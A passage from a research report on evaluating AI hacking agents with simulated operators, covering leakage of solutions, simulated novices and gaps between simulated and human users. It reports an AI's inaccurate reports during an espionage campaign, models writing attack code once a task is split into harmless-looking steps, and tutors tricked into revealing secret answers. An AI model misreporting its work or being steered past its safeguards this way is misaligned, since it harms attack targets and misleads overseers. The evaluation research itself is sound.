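These results are dated, since agents in 2026 can complete far longer attacks alone. The 43-point difference is still large enough to be interesting, but it should not all be credited to the operator. The autonomous agent carried one growing memory through the whole task, while the assisted agent started each sub-task with a clean one. Gioacchini and colleagues list clearing the memory as one reason for the improvement, because it removed text that could distract the model. Separating the two effects would have required a third version, in which the agent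 reported and cleared its memory at regular intervals but received only a stock message to continue.

The result also assumes a human tester who already knows the vulnerabilities, according to the peer-reviewed version of *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues, 2025), which leaves other kinds of operator to future work. The description of the experiment omits how many people took part, what experience they had and whether they were the researchers themselves. The 64% is therefore best read as what GPT-4o could do with help from someone who knew where the weakness was, an advantage a real attacker facing an unfamiliar system wouldn't have.

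The operator's knowledge matters most at the stage where the agent identifies the weakness. On the real-world tasks, the assisted agent completed that stage every time, and the autonomous agent about half the time. An operator who knows the weakness can steer the agent to it, so the perfect score may be weak evidence of the agent's own ability to find flaws. The later stages are more informative, because the agent still had to carry out the attack. It did so on nine of the 11 tasks, though on one of those nine it ran out of steps before it could submit the flag.

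Even with help from an informed operator, the agent failed 12 tasks. In some of them, it kept trying one type of attack when the task required another.

### The same loop with a model as operator

The pseudocode below puts a language model where AutoPenBench has a person. The brief contains the operator's role, instructions and any private notes.

```
INPUT: goal, operator_brief, step_limit, subtask_limit,
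       message_limit, token_limit

operator_log     ← operator_brief + goal
agent_memory     ← empty
last_observation ← "Workstation ready"
steps    ← 0
messages ← 0

while steps < step_limit and messages < message_limit:

    # In AutoPenBench, a person writes this message.
    message  ← OPERATOR_MODEL(operator_log, token_limit)
    messages ← messages + 1
    if message = STOP:
        return "operator stopped"

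    subtask_steps ← 0
    repeat:
        action           ← AGENT(message, agent_memory, last_observation)
        last_observation ← RUN(action)
        agent_memory     ← agent_memory + action + last_observation
        steps            ← steps + 1
        subtask_steps    ← subtask_steps + 1
        if action submits the correct flag:
            return "solved"
    until SUBTASK_DONE(message, agent_memory)
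          or subtask_steps = subtask_limit
          or steps = step_limit

    report           ← AGENT_REPORT(agent_memory)
    agent_memory     ← empty
    last_observation ← report
    operator_log     ← operator_log + message + report

return "out of budget"
```

The evaluator can change the operator by replacing a single function. If `OPERATOR_MODEL` shows the log to a person and waits for a typed reply, the session has a human operator. If it returns the full goal once and "continue" every time after that, the session becomes an autonomous baseline with the same reports and memory clearing. The AutoPenBench comparison lacked such a baseline. Keeping everything else fixed also makes paired sessions possible. The operator model uses computation of its own, so the baseline may still need a bigger budget for a fair comparison.

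### Design choices

Existing systems have made quite different choices about the party that talks to the agent:

| System | What that party sees | When it speaks | Can it act? | What ends the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (Yao and colleagues) | Its instructions and the chat | When the agent writes to it | No | Its stop signal |
| τ²-bench (Barres and colleagues) | Its instructions, the chat and its phone | When the agent writes to it | Yes, if the agent asks | One of its end signals |
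| MINT (Wang and colleagues) | The agent's work so far | After every turn | No | A correct answer, two wrong answers or the turn limit |
| AutoPenBench (Gioacchini and colleagues) | The agent's report | After each sub-task | It sends sub-tasks only | The agent's final answer or the step limit |

**What the operator sees.** A report written by the agent is quick to read, but it may leave out the one line of output that mattered. It may also be wrong, as some of Claude's reports were in the espionage campaign, and an operator who sees only the report couldn't tell. The full log avoids these problems but makes the operator unrealistically attentive, since a model can read thousands of lines that a person would skim. A live terminal shows the output as it appears and is the closest to watching the agent work. It only makes sense if the operator can interrupt a running command, and the evaluator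 then has to decide how much time passes while the operator thinks. A sensible default is to show the model whatever the human operators it represents would have on their screens.

**When the operator may speak.** In MINT, GPT-4's comments raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 15.1 points when they came after every turn, and by 4.1 points when they came only after a proposed answer. The evaluator can therefore change the result a lot by changing only when the operator speaks. The evaluator could also let the operator speak when the agent asks for help, or after a set number of steps without progress. Whatever the rule, the operator needs an explicit option to say nothing, because a chat model produces a reply whenever the software calls it.

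An evaluation can limit both the number and the length of the operator's messages. The human helpers in the pair-hacking example and in *Feyospace-v1* needed only three or four turns, so about five messages would be a reasonable starting limit for operators of this kind, though not for ones who approve each action. A 60-token message has room for a suggestion, but a 2,000-token message could contain a finished program, and the evaluation would then measure the operator's hacking ability as well as the agent's. The strictest limit would let the operator only approve or reject. When Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4's comments to a verdict of good or bad, the gain fell from 15.1 points to 2.7, so most of the benefit evidently came from what the comments said.

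The simplest simulated operator can only send text. If the human operators can also supply files, restart a machine or stop a command, the evaluator can give the model tools for exactly those actions. τ²-bench is a useful precedent. Its simulated customer operates a phone through tools that each do one narrow thing and return a plain result. Its rule that the customer should act only when the agent asks may not carry over, since a human operator will often step in unprompted. Giving the operator an unrestricted terminal would usually be a mistake, because the operator could then finish the task by itself, and a captured flag would no longer show that the agent had done the work.

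The decision about whether a task is solved should be separate from the decision about whether to continue. Only the flag or the final state of the system should determine whether the task is solved, because the operator model or the agent might claim a success that hasn't happened. The operator's instructions should determine whether it continues. A realistic operator should perhaps be able to give up, as people do, but one that gives up too early will make the agent look weaker than it is. The log should record why each session ended.

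The log should also have a category for refusals. In the AutoPenBench trials, OpenAI's o1-preview failed all five attempts at the simplest task, mainly because its safeguards blocked the work. An operator model has to write instructions for breaking into a computer, so its own safeguards could stop a session that the agent would have completed. Such a failure doesn't measure the agent's ability, and an evaluator who counts it as an ordinary failure will underestimate the risk.

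### One task through the loop

Suppose a practice network has three machines, A, B and C, and the agent must retrieve a string stored on C. The agent has 30 steps, with at most 10 per sub-task. The operator knows the goal but not the solution, sees only the reports, and may send up to five messages.

The operator's first message is "List the machines you can reach and say what each one is for. Don't try to get into any of them yet." The agent takes four steps, then reports that machine A stores documents, B has a login page and C refuses all connections. The software clears the agent's memory and passes the report to the operator.

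The operator reasons that the documents may explain why C refuses connections, and writes: "Leave B alone for now. Read the documents on A and tell me if any of them mention C." After four steps, the agent finds a note saying that C accepts connections only from A. It then ignores the advice about B and spends its other six steps on the login page, reaching the limit for the sub-task. The report contains one sentence about the note and a long description of the failed logins.

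The third message is: "The note about C is what you need. Connect to C from A and look for the string there." The agent does this in five steps and submits the string. The program confirms that it is correct, and the session ends after 19 of the 30 steps and three of the five messages.

The operator's last message only picked out which of the agent's own findings to follow up. Different settings would have changed the session. An operator that could read the full log and speak after every step could have stepped in as soon as the agent turned to B, avoiding most of the six wasted steps. If the operator's private notes had included the solution, it could have sent the agent to A at the start. And if the report had left out the sentence about C, clearing the memory would have destroyed the agent's only record of it, and the operator might have sent the agent to search somewhere else.

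### Role-play for training data

Cyber-Zero superficially resembles a simulated steered evaluation, since one model plays a CTF contestant while another imitates the terminal and gives hints. Zhuo and colleagues started with 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved challenges, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions. The contestant saw only the task description and the list of files. The models played through each write-up three times, in sessions of up to 40 turns.

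The team then threw away every session that didn't end with the correct flag or that failed checks on format or consistency with the write-up. After a limit on length, 9,464 sessions remained as training data. Fine-tuning on them raised the average score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, from 20.3% to 33.4% on three CTF benchmarks made up of real challenges.

The 9,464 sessions kept for training can't be used to measure a success rate, because they leave out the failures. Dividing 9,464 by the total of 18,564 sessions (three runs of 6,188 write-ups) wouldn't give a success rate either, since some successful sessions will have failed the other checks. The computer was also simulated, and a terminal model that knows the solution might accept a command that would fail on a real machine. Training can tolerate some errors of this kind, but in an evaluation they would directly affect the score.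 Simulating the operator is a much smaller step than simulating the whole environment, and a cyber evaluation with a simulated operator should still run the agent's commands on real software.

An evaluator could still mark hints the way Cyber-Zero does. Its terminal model put each hint between special markers, which kept it separate from the command's output. With the same markers, an evaluator could count an operator's interventions, check that none contained the flag, and rerun a session from just before a hint to see whether the agent would have succeeded without it.

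## What the simulated operator knows and whom it represents

A simulated customer needs only a description of its request. In τ-bench, GPT-4 can play a customer for a whole conversation from a few sentences about a water bottle and a pet bed. A simulated operator also needs expertise, because providing it is the reason to include an operator. That expertise can come from the operator model's training or from private notes that the evaluator gives it. Knowledge from training is hard to match to a particular kind of person, since nobody set the model's knowledge of hacking to a professional's or a novice's level. Notes are easier to control, but if they contain the solution, the agent may succeed just by following directions.

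*VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, describes a milder version of the problem, in which a simulated user needs enough information to be realistic but not so much that the task becomes trivial. Its simulator works from a fixed to-do list and can't see the preferences that the agent has to discover. A to-do list is enough to simulate a customer, but an operator with nothing else couldn't correct the agent's mistakes.

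### Four amounts of knowledge

In the website task from the opening example, the way in is through an old backup. The evaluator could give the operator any of four sets of notes.

| Private notes | What the operator might write | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| None | "You've spent twenty commands on passwords. What else have you found?" | A tester who has never seen the system |
| General method advice | "Before you guess anything, list every file the site exposes." | A tester following a standard checklist |
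| Staged hints | "Something on this server is out of date." If the agent stays stuck: "Look at the backup." | A CTF organizer helping a stuck player |
| Full solution | Anything, including what the backup contains | The person who built the task |

Without notes, the operator has only the skills and knowledge its model already has. Instructing it to act as an expert may draw these out but can't add to them. An operator that is the same model as the agent may therefore have little to offer, as when GPT-4 advised itself in MINT.

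General advice is the same for every task, so it shouldn't contain any particular solution. It can still hint at one if its writer has seen the tasks, so it's better to have someone who hasn't seen them write it.

Research outside security offers an example of staged hints. In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated user the complete specification of a task and the agent a vague version. When the agent asks a question, the simulated user reveals the least sensitive information that answers it and labels the reply with the highest sensitivity level disclosed. Similar labels in a cyber evaluation would let an evaluator report how much help each success had needed. Someone would have to check the labels, though, because the model that gives the help also writes them.

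Ma and colleagues also measured how much the withheld information affected scores. On a software-repair benchmark, putting the complete specification in the agent's prompt raised scores by a factor of 2.3 to 10.6. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from 0.031 to 0.329. For all four agents, the full specification made more difference than switching to another agent. The information holder's willingness to share may also matter. The simulated user's assigned persona could make its replies indirect or incomplete. When a cooperative planner replaced this user, one agent's score rose from 0.135 to 0.298 and another's from 0.035 to 0.196. The same change made no consistent difference on customer-service tasks.

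An operator with the full solution represents the task's author rather than a typical attacker, but this setting helps diagnose why an agent fails. If the agent fails even when its operator knows every step, as happened on 12 of AutoPenBench's tasks, it probably can't carry out the attack, and better ideas alone wouldn't help. An evaluator could run all four settings as part of a wider set of comparison conditions.

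### How a solution leaks

An operator can give the solution away without stating it. If the evaluator forbids it to reveal what the backup contains, it can still ask, "Are you sure you've read everything in the backup?" Someone who didn't know the answer would have no reason to pick that file out of a dozen others, so the question shows the agent where to look.

Praise can have the same effect. Suppose the agent proposes a next step each turn, and the operator writes "good idea" only when the step leads towards the flag. Each reply is a yes-or-no answer about the solution, and k such answers can distinguish between up to 2ᵏ possibilities, so five are enough to pick one lead out of 32 if the agent chooses its proposals well. Silence also gives away information about the solution when the operator speaks up only after the agent has left the right path.

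*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) defines leakage in a way that covers these cases. A tutor leaks if it states the answer without permission, or if it narrows the search so much that the learner no longer works out the key step. Permission depends on the situation. For example, "Look at the backup" is legitimate when the evaluator has approved it as a staged hint, but it is a leak when the operator is supposed to give only general advice.

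Telling a model to keep a secret isn't a reliable safeguard. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) instructed two small open models to tutor without giving away final answers. A scripted learner then claimed either to be a teacher who needed the answer key or to have finished the problem and want to check it. This worked in 67% of attempts on one tutor and 75% on the other. Larger models may resist better. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports that the exact answer appeared in up to about 8% of hints from a small Llama model and about 2% from a larger one. An agent under test can ask its operator for the flag in the same way.

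*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember users' preferences, has stronger controls. The simulated user writes its private reasoning in separate blocks that the assistant never sees. A program searches each visible message for forbidden terms, and another model reviews it. If a message fails the program's check, the simulator has to rewrite it. A later audit found no leaks, but it rightly didn't count feedback as leakage, because the assistant is supposed to learn preferences from the user's reactions. In a hacking test, selective praise would reveal the solution, and the same checks could miss it. The simplest protection is to leave the solution out of the notes.

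### How to measure leakage

If the notes contain the solution, the evaluator can check the finished logs for leaks. One way is to list the facts the solution depends on, mark when the agent first found each one, and flag any earlier message that supplied it.

The coders need a rule for borderline messages. In the tutoring benchmark *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a message leaks if it states part of the answer or a key intermediate result, even in an equivalent form. Confirming what the student has already said or hinting at a direction doesn't count. "Look at the backup" could pass under that rule and fail under Kadir's, so the evaluator should choose the rule before reading any logs. A graded scale may be more informative than a yes or no. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) scores leaks from 0 to 3, separating material that may not have been useful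 from material that clearly broke the rules but wasn't enough to pass the task.

Counting facts still misses what the agent can do with them. Muttineni and colleagues deal with this by keeping a ledger for each learner. They break a solution into steps, where each step uses some method and may depend on earlier steps. If D is the set of steps whose results the tutor has disclosed and M is the set of methods it has shown, then the learner can now work out C, the smallest set for which

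C = D ∪ {v : the method for v is in M, and every step that v depends on is in C}

The software holds back a reply if C would include the final answer or cover more than a set share of the steps the learner hasn't yet completed alone.

Suppose the website task has four steps: find the backup, get a password out of it, log in as the administrator and read the file. The agent has found the backup, and the operator reveals the password. A learner who knows none of the methods has gained one of the three remaining steps, which a limit of 50% would allow. But a modern agent knows how to log in and read a file, so its M includes those methods from the start, and C covers the whole task. One disclosed fact can therefore give a strong agent all the remaining steps, so a limit designed for weak agents would be too loose.

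The other method is to have a second model guess the solution. In its simplest form, the guesser sees only the task description and the operator's messages, and tries to name the weakness. The trouble is that operators often repeat what the agent has found, so a correct guess may owe nothing to the notes. A better version gives the guesser the agent's log up to some point, with and without the operator's next message:

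information added = P(correct guess | log and message) − P(correct guess | log alone)

The operator's honest expertise also adds information, so the evaluator needs to separate its effect from that of the notes. Two copies of the operator, one with notes and one without, can each comment on the same log. Suppose the guesser is right 20% of the time from the log alone, 30% after reading the message from the copy without notes, and 70% after reading the message from the copy with notes. The operator's own knowledge then added 10 percentage points, and the notes added another 40.

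Looking for an unexpected jump in the agent's success rate would be easier, but it can miss leaks. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and varied which of seven models played the customer. The customers' most common mistake was to volunteer information before the agent had asked for it. When this happened, the agent's pass rate was on average about 4 percentage points lower, although a leak would be expected to raise it. But in successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls when the customer had volunteered information, so it got the same credit for less work. A leaked hacking solution would presumably help an agent much more than an unprompted phone number does.

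Jain and Sandhu found the leaks by having a model write four to eight criteria for each task and then grade the conversations against them. Each criterion was tied to an exact passage in the customer's private instructions. The grader made mistakes. Of 54 phone-support conversations in which the customer had failed to carry out a required action on the phone, 23 still passed every criterion. An evaluator who relies on model graders should therefore have people read a sample of the logs, and use a program for anything a program can check.

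### Two earlier ways to control help

In 2024, two teams tried to control how much help an agent received. One replaced the operator with questions written in advance, and the other set rules for its human operators. The models they tested are long out of date, but the difficulties they met would also affect a simulated operator.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides each of 40 tasks from professional CTF competitions into subtasks. The agent answers a series of questions leading to the flag, with at most five steps and one answer per question. The answer to the last question is always the flag, so the success rate on that question can be compared with the success rate of agents that get no questions.

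The questions raised the average success rate across the eight models only from 9.7% to 10.9%, a difference of half a task. Llama 3.1 405B solved three more tasks with the questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer. In a later test with three attempts and a better terminal, the questions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 20% to 27.5%. The hardest task it solved without them had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, and the hardest it solved with them had taken just over two hours. The comparison is imperfect because an agent without the questions had 15 steps in total, while an agent with them had up to 25 on a task with five subtasks.

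Fixed questions take little effort to use and are identical for every agent, but they can also give away answers. In one published example, the agent must first identify the file that contains a flaw in the login check. The next question is about a detail of that flaw and includes the file name. GPT-4o answered the first question incorrectly, received the correct file name in the second, and went on to capture the flag. Fixed questions also can't be adapted to an agent that is doing well on a different route, or that has misunderstood something the questions don't cover.

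Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, kept human operators but tried to make them all behave alike. They used the early, human-operated version of PentestGPT on 13 practice machines divided into 152 tasks. Their 25 rules ban hints, limit most steps to five attempts and specify what to paste back from a website. When a task needs human judgment, the operator may do only what someone without penetration-testing knowledge could do.

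One rule undermines that standard by letting the operator choose a command that will succeed when the model lists many while exploring a system. Making that choice takes expertise or a copy of the solution. Another exception let operators ask the model for clarification. Isozaki and colleagues thought this helped Llama 3.1 405B, which tended to give vaguer advice than GPT-4o. Llama completed 65 tasks and GPT-4o 52, but it's unclear how much of the gap came from the clarifications.

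When testers compared notes, the team also found that it had to add rules to keep their actions consistent, and it accepted that no set of rules would remove all bias. Isozaki and colleagues no longer call the benchmark "automated" in the abstract of the version they published in 2025. A language model could apply all 25 rules without getting tired or comparing notes. But it would need the solution to choose the successful command, and it would have to ignore most of what it knows to act like someone without security training.

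### Novices before and after agents

Whether an evaluator should simulate a novice depends on how much the operator's skill still matters, and RAND's two studies support different conclusions about that.

Aguirre and colleagues ran a trial, commissioned by the UK's AISI, from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three complete attack chains. AI access mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether they finished a chain, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with technical backgrounds. Novices' gains were largest on the opening questions, which suggests that the models were better at helping them start than at helping them finish.

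Sperisen and colleagues retested the challenges with Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and reported the results as reflecting AI capabilities in April 2026. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to work around frozen processes. The reported time and cost may be slightly too low, because one model used progress that a different model had left on the target. Anyone who compares operators on the same task should reset the system between sessions.

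The retest differed from the trial in at least three ways. It used newer models. An agent ran the commands, whereas the trial's participants had used chatbots. No novices took part, which removed their typing errors, misread output and abandoned attempts. The retest doesn't show how a real novice would do with Claude Code, since RAND's own researchers were in charge of the agent.

Three further tests on the same challenges would help separate these causes. Running the 2025 models as agents with the same simple prompts would show how much of the improvement came from newer models. Giving new participants the 2026 models as chatbots would show whether better models help when people still have to enter the commands themselves. Having novices direct the 2026 agent would show how many of its successes it could repeat with them in charge. A simulated novice could replace the human participants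 in the last two tests at lower cost, but only if it made a novice's mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that the switch from chatbots to agents mattered even with 2025 models. In the campus CTF, an agent working alone outscored nearly every team that had a chat assistant. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest held during the RAND trial. About 73% of teams using agents with human oversight finished at least one challenge, against 46% of human-only teams, and the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose their own group, as in the contest that Xi and colleagues describe, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap.

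On challenges like RAND's, the operator's skill may hardly matter any more. When an agent solves 95% of tasks alone, an operator can raise its score by at most 5 percentage points, so comparing expert and novice operators requires tasks that the agent often fails.

### A script in place of a novice

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, avoided having to simulate a novice by writing the novice's requests in advance. They devised eight attack tasks that a "script kiddie", a low-skilled attacker who depends on other people's tools, might attempt. They broke each task into harmless-looking steps, which experts checked for feasibility, and gave the steps to ten models. The models rarely refused, even though they recognized the safety concerns when asked separately, and most of them produced complete, working code.

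The script is repeatable and can't leak anything by accident, but it doesn't really represent a novice. Someone who understood the attack well had to choose and order the steps, and a beginner might never think of that sequence. The results show what the models would do for a novice who already had a sound plan.

The team also ran a study in which 38 human novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Participants with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). But when the researchers combined the results task by task, a participant with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming one without it, and the interval of 46% to 72% includes an even chance. Mid-2025 models probably helped, but by less than one might expect from the working code in the scripted test. Simulating a novice who uses every piece of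 code correctly would therefore overstate the benefit.

### Can a capable model play a novice?

A model that plays a novice has to keep its expert knowledge out of every message. Nobody seems to have tested whether models can do this for hacking, but research on simulated schoolchildren is discouraging.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. Half of the pupils served as the main reference group and got 69% of the answers right. Six models, told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may make mistakes, scored between 96% and 98.5%, and the stronger models tended to be the least realistic. Telling models to answer as a below-average pupil was unreliable, because one of the two models tested largely ignored the instruction. Randomly changing some right answers to wrong ones matched the pupils'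 average score but not their pattern of mistakes, because pupils find some questions harder than others.

Taking information away worked better. Balog and Bakken had the model pick out four facts from the text, then removed the text and made the model answer from those facts alone. With the best model, the gap between the simulated and real averages shrank from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. Even then, the difficulty of questions for simulated pupils correlated only weakly with their difficulty for real pupils, at 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils.

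An evaluator could borrow the idea by showing a simulated novice only part of the agent's output. The simulated novice would notice less, but it would still know as much about hacking, because that knowledge is in the model's weights. The answers to a reading test are in the text, which the researchers can remove. A weaker model would know less, but it might also misread instructions that any human novice would understand.

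Long conversations seem to make the problem worse. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that are supposed to hold on to particular misconceptions while a teacher questions them. In a subtraction exercise, the team reran moments when GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much skill. The model did so again in 62% of runs when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 88% when it saw the whole conversation first. Because the team chose moments where the model had already failed, these rates don't measure how often it fails in general. But the rise from 62% to 88% is a reason not to approve a simulated novice on the strength of a few test questions.

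More capable models generally slipped less often in that study, which seems to contradict the reading test. The difference may be due to the instructions. Xu and colleagues gave each simulated pupil a list of what they knew, what they got wrong and how they reasoned, and a stronger model may be better at sticking to such a list. "A typical 10- or 11-year-old" gives it much less to follow. If so, a simulated novice needs a detailed profile, such as "can run a command that someone else has written, but doesn't know what a network port is". More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, which slipped slightly more often in conversation with high reasoning effort than with none.

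The evaluator also cannot check a simulated novice by asking what it knows. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told simulated survey respondents that they had never heard of certain real products, substances and organizations. The respondents never claimed to know them when questioned, but they rated the real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names. The effect is small, and without a human comparison we can't tell how far it departs from what real people would do. But an operator makes the same sort of judgment whenever it decides which of an agent's ideas sounds promising. A simulated novice could deny all knowledge of an attack, as instructed, and still favor the lead that an expert would choose.

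*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models can't "unknow" expert methods and need explicit controls, which could sit outside the model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes an external control that would suit a simulated novice. A supervisor model estimates the probability that a person with a given background would know a fact or method, and lets the simulated person use it with that probability. If 10% of novices would recognize a certain weakness, the operator could mention it in about 10% of sessions. The idea is at an early stage, and the supervisor's estimates of what novices know could be wrong just as easily as the operator's. A short quiz for the human novices in the study would provide measured rates on which to base those estimates.

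## What happened when simulated users were compared with people

τ-bench's simulated customers are easy to replace with people, because the benchmark already has written instructions for each customer. Two teams did this in studies published in early 2026. They gave people the customers' instructions, had them chat with an AI agent, and graded the results with the benchmark's own program. The tasks involve shopping and air travel, not hacking, but the studies measure directly how an agent's success rate changes when a language model takes a person's place.

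### Eighteen shop tasks in four countries

For *Lost in Simulation*, researchers at UC Irvine and the AI company Cohere recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They also divided the US participants by dialect and age, which made nine groups in total, eight of about 40 people and one of 22. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers removed personality cues such as "you are detail-oriented" from the instructions so that neither the people nor the simulated users would act them out.

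To choose the tasks, the team ran the benchmark's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. It then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% by design. With the US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, a simulation error of about 5 percentage points.

An average can hide larger errors that cancel out, so the team also compared the success rates at each level of difficulty. It took a weighted average of the gaps and called this the expected calibration error, a name borrowed from tests of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

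calibration error = Σ_b w_b × |s_b(people) − s_b(simulated)|

Here s_b is the agent's success rate at difficulty level b, and w_b is the share of human sessions at that level. Suppose there are two levels, each with half the sessions. On hard tasks, the agent succeeds 20% of the time with simulated customers and 30% with people. On easy tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time with simulated customers and 60% with people. The calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points. But the overall success rate is 50% with simulated customers and 45% with people, so the simulation error is only 5 points.

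The real results looked much like this, with a calibration error of 15.1 points for the US participants. The two largest gaps were in opposite directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved in 60% of simulated runs.

The simulation also matched some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries weren't significant. On average, the simulation had almost no error for the Standard American English speakers but overstated success by more than 10 points for the African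 American Vernacular English speakers. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer in 62.2% of those where a person played the customer and 40.0% of those where a model did. They blamed the agent in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them, which a language model does less often. An evaluator who studied only the simulated failures would have concluded that the agent's mistakes were the main problem.

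In a separate test without human participants, the team ran all 115 shop tasks with different models playing the customer. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking gave results in between. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use software tools and can ask a simulated user for help, found less variation. When different models played its user, the main score of an agent running GPT-5.5 had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, though the agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. An evaluator who reports a result from a single simulator should name the model, because another one could give a noticeably different score.

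### A comparison of 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covers all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Three groups of people, 451 in total, each played the customer in the full set of tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers used a model to exclude sessions from the results if the participant had played the role poorly or answered the survey carelessly. They then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks.

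The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one, so the simulation error was as high as 14 percentage points.

The team also built a User-Sim Index, which scores each simulator from 0 to 100 on its resemblance to the human participants. It is the plain average of six parts:

| Part | What it compares | An example |
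|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | People sent messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, GPT-4o 1.0% |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | On 50 tasks, people used 32% of their words in the first two messages, GPT-5-mini 43% |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | People expressed uncertainty in 7.3% of messages, GPT-4o in 14.6% |
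| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | People changed approach in 8.4% of messages, GPT-4o in 19.1% |
| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rates at each level of difficulty | GPT-5.1 had a calibration error of 17.2 points |
| Evaluative alignment | Ratings of the agent in a survey after the chat | GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did |

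For each feature of the first four parts, the score compares the simulator's value M with the human value H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48 on a scale where identical values give 100. The calibration part is 100 minus the calibration error in points, and the survey part is 100 minus the average disagreement as a percentage of the rating scale.

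The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, well below the 92.7 that human groups scored when compared with one another.

The simulators cooperate, give complete information early and rarely complain when something goes wrong, which the researchers say creates an "easy mode" for the agent. In one example, a conversation about returning an air purifier took three turns with GPT-4o as the user and eight with a person, because the person gave only fragments of information, and only when asked.

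This is a reasonable explanation for the higher success rates, but the study doesn't prove it. Most of the behavioral measures count words and phrases, and those for reactions to errors cover all of a customer's messages, not just the ones that follow an agent's mistake. The team also tried to make GPT-5-mini a less easy customer by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and gave away less at the start, which made its behavior more human in those respects. But its success rates moved further from the human ones, with calibration error rising from 18 to 29 points, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

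More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the smaller, older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. OpenAI's models were the exception, improving from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

The index can also be a poor guide for someone who mainly wants the right success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between different groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index score but a larger calibration error, 11.9 points. In a cyber evaluation, it matters more that the operator gives the agent the right amount of help than that it writes like a penetration tester.

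### Do the two studies disagree?

*Lost in Simulation* found that simulated users understate success on the hardest tasks, while the Sim2Real study found that they usually inflate it. Overall, the simulated success rate was higher than the human one in both studies, by about 5 points for the US participants in *Lost in Simulation* and by up to 14 points in the Sim2Real study. The disagreement is about the hardest tasks, and may be partly due to how *Lost in Simulation* sorted its tasks.

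Five runs are too few to establish how hard a task is. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% level. The same task would probably look easier in new runs, even with the same simulated customer. In this study, people played the customer in the new runs, so some of their apparent advantage on the "impossible" tasks would have appeared whoever played the customer.

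A rough calculation suggests how large the effect is. Suppose the tasks' true success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters (about 0.84 and 0.54) chosen to match GPT-4o's original results on the shop tasks, 61% in a single run and 25% in all eight. If a task succeeded in k of five runs, its expected success rate in new runs is then

(k + 0.84) / (5 + 1.38)

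The formula gives these results for the two levels with the largest gaps:

| Success in the five sorting runs | Expected in new simulated runs | Measured with US participants |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 13% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 39.0% |

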